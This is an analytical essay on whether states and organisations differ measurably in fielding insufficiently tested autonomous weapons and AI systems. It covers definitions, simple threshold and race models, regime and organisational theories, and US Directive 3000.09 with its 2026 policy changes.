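# Do States and Organisations Differ Measurably in Fielding Unverified Autonomous Systems?

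## The claims, and what would count as a measured difference

An unverified autonomous system is a machine that an armed force, company or other organisation puts into real use before adequate independent tests have shown that it works in the conditions of that use. Examples include some driverless cars, some AI models and some weapons that choose their own targets. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) that about 40 militaries have deployed such weapons since the early 1980s. Most of the older ones follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer ones use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from example data, and testers find it hard to foresee how these weapons will behave in different surroundings.

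Commentators often say that some states, armed services or companies move from trials to real use more readily than others. They disagree about which ones and mostly argue from single examples.

### The claims and their holders

One common claim is that authoritarian states field such systems sooner because nothing restrains them. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that Russia had come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone, "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives a different reason, which is that autocrats often distrust their own soldiers, and robotic units let a few loyalists do the work of many. The claim that nothing restrains authoritarian states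 is too strong, at least for China's AI industry. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington institute, argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that the gravest risks of Chinese AI models come from the country's political system, but he also reports that developers there must pass a mandatory security assessment before they release a model to the public. Remler regards the assessment as an instrument of party control, but it is still a restraint on release.

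The companion claim is that law and oversight slow democracies down. The Jackson School of International Studies' *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* describes the US military as still cautious on ethical grounds and preferring weapons under human supervision. Bondar and Mande consider that caution a disadvantage, since Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. However, part of the supposed burden does not exist. Horowitz pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and analysts often cite a US requirement for a human "in the loop", but US policy contains no such requirement.

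Other writers see the same military as reckless. They mainly cite a January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself. In it Secretary Pete Hegseth told his commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. He repeated the point in a speech, saying "we are blowing up these barriers", as reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability.

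Horowitz holds nearly the opposite view. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," he told Schneider, because an unreliable weapon endangers the people who fire it. He made two qualifications that supporters of this view tend to omit. He was talking about the United States, and allowed that "maybe there are militaries we should worry about". He also said that the incentives and procedures that discipline soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

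The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, argues in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones of their own, and so lowered the threshold for military use. In its announcement, the institute says this has normalised systems that are "untested, unreliable". Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on military AI, denies in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that an AI arms race exists, but warns that competitors who think they are in one will cut corners on testing. He attributes the risk to that belief rather than to any kind of actor.

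### Terms

Bondar and Mande state that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, but later in the same paper they state that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" changes meaning between them, and much of the literature has the same problem. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn complain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that flies without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill.

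American writers mostly take their terms from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

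Small differences in how a weapon is used can decide whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A munition is semi-autonomous if its crew sends it after a particular formation of tanks, but autonomous if they send it to find any tank of a certain model, because the department does not accept a type of target as a selected group. Homing missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same missile could therefore belong to different categories in two armies with different procedures. A CSIS paper argues that the definition should also cover software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, whereas Horowitz and Kahn hold that programs which recommend targets to commanders are not weapons. A count of fielded systems depends on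 which of these views it adopts.

An oven can illustrate the testing terms. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, for example that an oven set to 180 degrees reaches 180 degrees. Validation shows that the system does what its users need where they will use it, such as baking bread properly in an ordinary kitchen. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions, and ideally people independent of the programme run the test. A consumer association might lend the oven to thirty households for a month and record what happens. Test and evaluation is the whole process that produces this evidence. Fielding is delivery to paying customers or, for military systems, to units for real operations.

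War makes testing and fielding harder to tell apart. Hegseth's memorandum calls for "continuous field experimentation", with new tools in operators' hands and feedback within days. A unit that fires a prototype at a real enemy while engineers collect the data is arguably doing both. The 2023 directive excludes tests and experiments from "fielding" but includes any prototype that the department makes available for operational use, so under that definition the unit has fielded its prototype.

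### Degrees of verification

Horowitz described to Schneider a loitering munition with software trained to recognise Russian tanks. A loitering munition is an expendable drone that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Four hypothetical histories of this weapon show how wide a range of situations "unverified" can describe.

- A workshop installs the recognition software on Monday and a unit launches the drone at the enemy on Tuesday. Nobody has tested anything.
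- The developer has scored the software on tank pictures that it kept out of the training data. This verifies one component, on data of the developer's choosing.
- Government engineers have flown the complete drone on a range in summer, against parked tanks and without jamming. The whole system has met a specification, in easy conditions.
- Ordinary soldiers have flown it in winter against moving, camouflaged tanks under jamming. Independent testers ran the trial and scored the software on data that the developer had never seen.

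The last case resembles what the United States asks for on paper. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for an independent set of test data that shares no item with the developer's sets, stays hidden from the developer, and includes examples unlike those in training. Even this is not proof. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a fact sheet from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), concedes that the technology is too complex to test in all operating conditions. A system can also move back down the scale without being modified. If the winter-tested drone is sent to a desert, or the enemy changes its camouflage, the old evidence covers less of what the drone now encounters. A fair comparison of two states therefore has to ask how far up the scale each weapon was, and for which conditions, when its users first relied on it.

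### Risk tolerance, need, capacity and openness

Suppose two states put the same drone into service, but one does so two years earlier and on thinner evidence. Four different things could produce that gap, or the appearance of it, so the gap alone doesn't show that the earlier state was reckless. A little arithmetic helps to separate the four.

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails badly, *L* the harm if it does, and *B* the benefit of having it now instead of after more testing. Risk tolerance, *t*, is how much expected harm a decision-maker will accept per unit of benefit. The decision-maker fields the system now if

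*p* × *L* ≤ *t* × *B*.

Suppose early fielding carries a one-in-ten chance of a failure that does 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10. Two states both have a tolerance of 0.5, meaning their leaders will accept expected harm up to half the value of early fielding. If one state is at peace and early fielding is worth 4 units to it, its leaders will accept an expected harm of only 2, so they wait. If the other is at war and early fielding is worth 40, its leaders will accept 20 and go ahead. The two states decide differently only because *B*, the need, differs.

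Need is the easiest of the four to observe from outside. An analyst can record whether the state was at war in the year of fielding, how many soldiers it was losing, and how much of its drone fleet the enemy was jamming. CSIS estimates that drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that a typical mission requires three to six people for one drone. Fear of a rival can also raise the perceived need in peacetime. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how intense security competition can push states to deploy a technology before the end of its "break-in period", the error-prone months or years after a new capability appears.

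Capacity to test affects how well anyone knows *p*. A state needs good ranges and independent testers to find out whether the chance of failure is one in ten or four in ten, and otherwise has to guess. Budgets, staff numbers and range time can serve as measures of capacity, and they change over time. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, even as senators proposed to give that office more to check. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that gutting such capacity could endanger soldiers' lives. Capacity also depends on having suitable test methods. The 2024 test manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature.

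Openness about results determines what outsiders learn afterwards and is not part of the inequality. It can be measured by published test reports and public accident registers. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but this would count as openness only if people outside the department could read it.

Most of the claims are about risk tolerance, which nobody can observe directly. A written failure threshold would be the cleanest measure, but the 2023 directive refers only to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and gives no number. The next best measure is a peacetime decision to field a weapon despite an adverse test report, since neither urgent need nor ignorance can explain that decision. Researchers can also present officers from different countries with the same imaginary weapon, error rate and threat,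 and compare their answers. Speeches and memoranda are weak evidence of risk tolerance. When Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", he is telling them to assume a high *B* whatever the actual situation, which doesn't show how much harm he would accept for a given benefit.

### Obstacles to comparison

Secrecy can hide whether a system is in service or even exists, and test histories are harder still to obtain. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on the order for nuclear retaliation, and Horowitz notes that specialists still disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. In 2018 Vladimir Putin spoke of a nuclear-armed underwater drone, now named Poseidon, and outsiders disagree about whether it exists.

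There are also few cases. The figure of forty militaries is based on weapons that include many defensive systems in use since the 1980s, but the dispute is about newer weapons that search for targets. On the narrowest definition, CSIS counts none of these. For AI in nuclear forces, Horowitz says that the evidence for an empirical assessment is lacking.

A confounder is a factor, such as being at war, that affects both who is compared and what is measured, and so can create a false difference. The contrast between Russia and the United States is badly confounded because Russia is both an autocracy and fighting a long war under heavy jamming. Ukraine is a far better comparison for Russia because it is fighting the same war under an elected government. Bondar and Mande put the two countries together in the lead, and both countries built their battlefield software starting from the needs of front-line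 units.

The disclosure problem is the most misleading, because it can reverse a ranking. The number of failures on the public record is roughly the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the share of failures that becomes known. For example, an open state and a closed state might each use a weapon 1,000 times. If the open state's weapon fails 2 percent of the time and 80 percent of the failures become known, 16 are on the record. If the closed state's weapon fails 8 percent of the time and 10 percent of the failures become known, 8 are on the record. The closed state then has half as many recorded failures, although its weapon failed four times as often. Uneven disclosure probably skews the existing literature in a similar way. Writers on automation often cite the US Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and they can do so partly because a US Army laboratory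 published a study of the system's problems. Remler similarly complains that rigorous research on AI models has concentrated on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". Outside testing is one remedy, though by his count the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, each of them weeks or months late. For weapons, the substitutes are wreckage, satellite pictures and the accounts of enemies, who have reasons to exaggerate.

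### What would confirm or refute each claim

The claim about authoritarian states would gain real support if, across several types of weapon, autocracies at war fielded comparable systems on less test evidence than democracies at war. It would be seriously weakened if Ukraine turned out to field weapons as early as Russia and on as little evidence. The difference between regime types would also have to be larger than the variation within each type. The United States, for example, went from a 2023 directive that requires "rigorous" testing to a 2026 memorandum that sets up a board with power to waive any requirement not fixed in statute, without a change in its form of government.

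Showing that law and oversight slow democracies would require dated records of systems that were technically ready but had to wait for legal or oversight review. Short reviews, or delays with other causes, would count against the claim. Bondar and Mande support the claim, but they attribute the American lag in battlefield software to fragmented programmes and grand top-down designs, which counts against it.

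The charge of recklessness requires cases in which a military fielded a system even though its own testers had reported serious faults and there was no emergency. A record of rejecting or postponing systems would weaken the charge. Horowitz's rival claim, that militaries are unusually careful, requires evidence that officers demand more reliability than civilians do from the same machine, or that armed forces wait longer than companies to field similar products. Both claims could be true of the same country if its operators are cautious and its political leaders are in a hurry, so the evidence has to show who made the decision.

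Evidence for the claim about companies would be that they test less thoroughly where no outsider checks, and then have accidents in the conditions they had not tested. Firms regularly holding back products because of their own test results, without a regulator forcing them to, would be evidence against it.

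## What theory predicts about who fields untested systems

### The fielding threshold

An army that has doubts about a new weapon can field it anyway or test it first. The better choice depends on what the test costs, what it is likely to find, and how much harm the army's leaders will accept. Suppose a new drone has a serious fault with probability *f*. Testing takes *T* months and costs *c*, and the army forgoes a benefit *b* for each month the drone is out of use. If the fault exists, the test finds it with probability *d*. If the test finds the fault, engineers repair it and the army avoids a loss *L*.

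If the army fields the drone at once, its expected loss is *fL*. If it tests first, it pays *bT* + *c* and still has an expected loss of *f*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the test misses some faults. Fielding the drone untested is therefore cheaper when

*f* < (*bT* + *c*) / (*dL*).

The right-hand side is the fielding threshold. Suppose a six-month test costs 2 units and finds 80 percent of faults, and a fault would do 100 units of damage. In peacetime the drone is worth 1 unit a month, so the threshold is (6 + 2)/80, or 0.10, and testing is worthwhile for any drone with more than a one-in-ten chance of a serious fault. In war the drone is worth 10 units a month, and the threshold rises to 62/80, or 0.775. Leaders who dislike accidents as much as before would now field a drone untested even if it probably had a serious fault.

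A change in the leaders' attitude has a much smaller effect. If peacetime leaders gave the loss only half its weight, which amounts to doubling their risk tolerance, the threshold would rise only from 0.10 to 0.20. Other changes to the example give these results:

| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Peace | 0.10 |
| Peace, leaders give the loss half its weight | 0.20 |
| Peace, the test finds only 40 percent of faults | 0.20 |
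| War | 0.775 |
| War, leaders give the loss double its weight | 0.39 |
| War, the test takes one month instead of six | 0.15 |

Poor test facilities have the same effect here as indifference to harm, since leaders gain little from a test that misses most faults. A cautious state at war has a higher threshold than a careless state at peace. Conduct alone therefore doesn't reveal risk tolerance.

Outsiders can infer more if they know the circumstances. An army might field the drone untested although its own engineers put the chance of a serious fault at 0.3. In peacetime, that decision makes sense only if the leaders give the loss at most a third of its full weight. In war, outsiders can infer almost nothing from it, because even leaders who gave the loss two and a half times its full weight would have done the same.

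The useful comparisons are therefore between decision-makers with similar needs and similar means of testing, such as two armies fighting the same war with the same type of drone, or two services of one state at peace that share test ranges. Comparing one army before and after a war begins would show how much need matters, if its leaders and test facilities stay the same. In each case, the analyst also has to know what chance of failure the leaders thought they were accepting.

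Scharre notes that even engineers and managers have no reliable accident rates for a technology still in development. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused an April 2000 crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager said that a funding deadline had mattered more than "making sure we'd done all the testing we could". Such a deadline raises *b* for the people running a programme, even when the country gains nothing from having the aircraft sooner.

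The threshold also assumes a choice between full use and no use. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on military ethics, recommends two intermediate options. Under graded autonomy, an army gradually lets a weapon do riskier tasks unsupervised, as a hospital does with trainee doctors. Under limited fielding, the army releases only some of the weapon's functions while testers examine the rest. If a limited version gave the wartime army half the drone's benefit during the test, the threshold would fall from 0.775 to 0.40.

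A state can have a strong need for an untested system even in peacetime. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that the states most willing to automate parts of their nuclear forces will be those that fear losing their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Other states are less likely to accept the risk, because automation copes badly with situations that its designers did not foresee. A weak nuclear power could therefore look more reckless than a strong one only because it has more to fear.

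### Races between rivals

So far *b* has been fixed, but the value of early fielding often depends on what rivals do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this problem as several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They note that their model also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to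 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. However, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the cost balance at

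*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

Knowledge of the others' progress changes the calculation. If every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. It can afford precautions only up to the point where the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.1. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones take fewer. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

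| Capability range and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. The abstract also states that danger grows the more teams know about each other, but the bottom row is an exception. The body of the paper discusses such cases, where less hostile rivals can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. The effect of extra rivals has an exception too. When teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

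Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins, so that a lead only improves a state's odds. In this model, public information is safer than private information unless small leads almost decide the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close. Their historical example is the American atomic bomb project, which was rushed partly because its scientists did not know how little progress Germany had made. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

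All the teams in the original model have the same attitude to disaster, yet they choose different safety levels when they know their own capability. A state's position in a race could therefore explain conduct that observers attribute to its character. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a hostile state that is only a little behind has the strongest reason to cut corners, because doing so gives it a real chance of winning. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, tends to hold back a risky technology until it catches up. The title of an experimental study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), states a similar finding.

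The 2013 model omits several features that matter for weapons. It has one prize and one moment of decision, but armies field many versions of a drone, and the second army to field one still benefits. The model also assumes that each team chooses a level of safety with known effects, so testing would reveal nothing. A disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, whereas a faulty drone mostly endangers its users and the people near its target. Drone users therefore have a stronger private reason to test than the model implies.

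The teams also cannot watch each other and stop. Two recent models of competing AI firms add this possibility. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety research advances at a steady rate while two firms choose how fast to develop. Under one pattern of play, the leading firm develops somewhat beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) covers the case where the danger is high relative to profits, so that each firm would stop if and only if the other did. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition. Armies that might agree to test systems before fielding them face a similar problem, because each would need a way to see that the other had tested.

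Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argues in the Center for a New American Security's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that military superiority does not guarantee security, because it can deter attacks but not accidents. New technologies also spread quickly to other countries, whose safety standards Danzig expects to be "less ambitious and less well funded" than American ones. Less ambitious standards suggest a greater tolerance of risk, while less funding means less capacity to test, and the two problems would need different remedies. Danzig recommends that the United States help its opponents control their technologies, which would make most sense if capacity were the problem.

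Scharre denies that an AI arms race exists, using political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 percent. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, roughly 0.7 percent of its budget. That figure is old, and higher spending could weaken this part of the argument. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. In terms of the threshold, a mistaken belief in a race raises *b* even if no rival is close. Leaders may find the belief hard to correct because, as *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out, nobody can tell from a weapon's appearance what software it contains.

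### Democracies and autocracies

Horowitz makes the usual argument about autocrats, that machines reduce their need for loyal soldiers. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, connects this argument to selectorate theory, which holds that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people whose support they need. A leader who could cheaply automate surveillance and repression would no longer have to keep those people satisfied.

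Democracies have their own reasons to automate. Horowitz argued in 2018 that military AI appeals to nearly every type of regime, and that elected governments can use it to keep soldiers out of danger and reduce the burden of war on the public. He added that rich countries with small populations or high labour costs, such as Australia and Canada, often struggle to recruit and would like to replace people with machines. Demand for autonomous weapons may therefore depend on wages and population as much as on the form of government.

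An autocrat could want robotic troops very much and still test them for years. To predict that he would skip testing, the argument needs a second step, which is usually that autocrats face less scrutiny. If no parliament, court or free press can expose a failure, it does the ruler less political damage, so he gives *L* less weight in the threshold.

An older version of this idea comes from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations judge risk mainly by the welfare of the regime or institution, whereas democratic governments also consider the risk to individuals. If he was right, a democracy's armed forces might judge a risky weapon much as an autocracy's would, and the difference between regimes would be clearer in civilian technology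 than in weapons.

Autocrats also have reasons for caution. A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines depends on those machines, and he could lose power if they fail or an enemy hacks them during an uprising. Suppose that loyalty problems make the drone in the peacetime example worth twice as much to him, but that a serious fault would also do him twice as much harm. His threshold is then 14/160, or about 0.09, slightly below the original leaders' 0.10, so he would test slightly more often than they would, despite wanting the drone more.

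The treatment of bad news probably has the opposite effect. Officers who expect punishment for reporting a fault have a reason to hide it. If only half the faults that testers find reach the ruler, *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and his threshold doubles to 0.20. He fields weapons on weaker evidence without being any more tolerant of risk, and he may not realise the evidence is weak. A ruler who suspects his officers are lying could instead hold the weapon back. Democracies have a milder form of the same problem, as the V-22's missed tests show.

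These arguments do not give a clear prediction about regime type. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Scharre quotes, thought Russia and China would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. Scharre does not support this forecast with test records from either country. The loyalty argument leads to narrower predictions that researchers could check. Autocrats who fear coups should automate earlier than secure ones, and they should start with the forces that guard the regime. If autocracies mostly automate the weapons they use against foreign armies, military need is the more likely explanation.

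### Differences between organisations within one state

Two services can behave very differently under the same government. Accident researchers have long disagreed about how much an organisation can do to make a dangerous technology safe.

Charles Perrow developed normal-accident theory, and Scott Sagan later applied it to nuclear weapons. It concerns systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees (complexity) and in which a failure in one part spreads before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). *Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explains that tight coupling calls for central control, because small mishaps escalate quickly, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. An organisation cannot fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents are inevitable. In 1979, for example, data from a training tape led US warning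 computers to report a major Soviet nuclear attack. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly warns in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that autonomous weapons could fail in harmful ways that their designers did not anticipate.

On this theory, organisations should differ mainly because their equipment differs. Two services that operate equally complex and tightly coupled weapons should have similar accident rates, even if one has a much better safety culture. If a missile battery becomes faster and more automated, it should have more system accidents even with the same crew. Testing should help less than its supporters hope, because the worst faults arise from combinations that nobody thought to test. If a test finds only 20 percent of faults, the peacetime threshold in the earlier example rises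 to 0.40. The higher threshold seems to favour fielding only because the calculation leaves out the option of not fielding the weapon at all, which someone who accepts normal-accident theory would take seriously.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin are associated with the rival view, high-reliability theory. Its supporters hold that certain organisations manage hazardous technology well. These organisations defer to experienced operators, study their own failures, and move authority between headquarters and the front line as the situation requires. The standard military examples are the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines.

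High-reliability theory predicts lasting differences between services that have the same laws, political leaders and even weapons. A service with the right habits should demand better evidence before it relies on a machine, and should keep doing so when the equipment changes. Differences in accident rates within the US armed forces fit this prediction. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of all deaths in the forces. He describes the submarine force as an exception and credits its extremely low accident rates to rigorous procedures.

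This record may not carry over to autonomous weapons in combat. Ding points out that many of the military operations in these studies, such as non-combat flights, protected safety from competing goals. A crew under attack must weigh safety against other goals. The theory also implies that written rules are an uncertain guide to practice, because experienced operators in reliable organisations sometimes bypass procedures to prevent an accident.

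Ding's main criticism of both theories is that they concentrate on what organisations do after they receive a system, whereas one study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions came during concept development. Ding therefore looks at how armed forces buy software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. By then, changing the design is slow and expensive, so known faults remain in the fielded product.

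Ding argues that the important differences are between programmes. One service could field a well-designed system and a dangerous one in the same year, depending on how early the developers listened to users. He supports this with accidents involving the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which he contrasts with the US Air Force's Kessel Run software, which its developers revised repeatedly. Because all his cases are American, the variation among them is unrelated to regime type, but they cannot show whether the United States differs from other countries.

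Slow procurement does not guarantee thorough testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet Scharre notes that it entered production before its first test flight.

Ding's argument also makes it harder to say who is being reckless. The iterative method he recommends gives operators unfinished software early, because their complaints reveal faults that engineers miss. A critic could describe the same practice as fielding an untested system. That description fits if units already rely on the software against an enemy, but not if they are trying it while developers can still change it.

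## Written rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons

Several governments publish rules on how their armed forces must test and approve new weapons. These rules are easier to compare than conduct, because anyone can read them and see when a government changes them. Eight questions cover most of what they might settle about autonomous weapons:

1. Does the state have a public rule specific to autonomy?
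2. Must the weapon pass realistic tests?
3. Are the testers independent of the programme?
4. Who approves the weapon?
5. Can anyone waive that approval?
6. Must the developer test again after changing the software?
7. Do lawyers check that the armed forces can use the weapon lawfully?
8. Does the state publish the results?

The United States has published unusually detailed answers, so its rules come first here.

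### The American directive

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a version from 2012. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand. If a company offered the US Army a drone that searches an area for tanks of a certain model and attacks any it finds, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon and would have to pass two senior reviews.

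The first review comes before formal development, which for smaller programmes begins after engineers have reviewed a preliminary design. Three people must approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. They check that the design leaves commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They also check that the drone will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or request further input from its operator. At this stage the developers need only a plan for realistic tests, but lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

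Testing includes engineering trials and operational tests against an enemy who adapts. Testers have to look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from how the parts interact, and confirm that programmers can quickly adapt the software to new data. The Department of Defense sets no required number of trials or maximum error rate in the directive. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and leaves detailed methods to other documents, such as the 2024 test manual with its hidden data sets. Two programmes could therefore both comply with the directive on very different amounts of evidence.

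The independence of testing depends on the size of the programme. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a Pentagon office separate from the weapon programmes, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others the department places under the office's oversight. For the remaining weapons, which could easily include a cheap drone, the armed service that will own them arranges the tests. The director has no vote in either senior review but has a representative on the working group that advises the reviewers.

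The second review comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the other two reviewers stay the same. They must now confirm that tests have assessed the drone's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended attack could do. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Lawyers must have finished their review, and the service must have a system for detecting when changes in the drone's surroundings or use could make it fail.

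Approval covers only the version the officials reviewed. If engineers train the drone to attack trucks as well as tanks, its targets differ substantially and it probably needs both reviews again. A small correction to the tank-recognition software needs no new senior review, but the service still has to test that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. A new kind of enemy jamming can also require more tests.

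Frequent software updates make the retesting rule hard to follow. If developers update a drone every two weeks and a full field trial takes six weeks, the army will have three newer versions by the time it finishes testing the first. The Department of Defense partly allows for this by calling for automated tools, such as simulation, wherever feasible. It reserves further tests of the whole system for larger changes in how the weapon behaves, so the rule's strictness depends on how realistic the simulations are.

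Some weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not at people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as a jammer that disables drones.

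These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The exemption also depends on how a commander uses the weapon. A gun that protects a ship from missiles would lose its exemption if a commander set it to search for people on shore.

The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need" at the request of any official who conducts them. The separate testing requirement still applies. The waiver provision makes military need an official reason for taking more risk, much as Ukraine has done with its fast wartime approvals.

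In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. The publication suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon with enough autonomy and lethality to require it, or every such weapon had received a waiver. The strict procedure may also have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, or encouraged them to have an operator choose the targets so that the weapon counted as semi-autonomous. A critic of American caution would count both effects as delay, but neither would appear in the record as a rejected weapon.

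### American rules in 2026

The US government has kept the 2023 directive while changing much of the policy around it. Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. It also redefined "Responsible AI", a term the Pentagon had used for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, the strategy specified that the term means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A comparison that only checked whether a state had a "responsible AI" policy would find one both before and after the change.

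Most of these usage policies belong to the companies that supply the models. Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their products. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. Suppliers' conditions do not replace government testing, but they had been an additional restraint that would not appear in military rulebooks.

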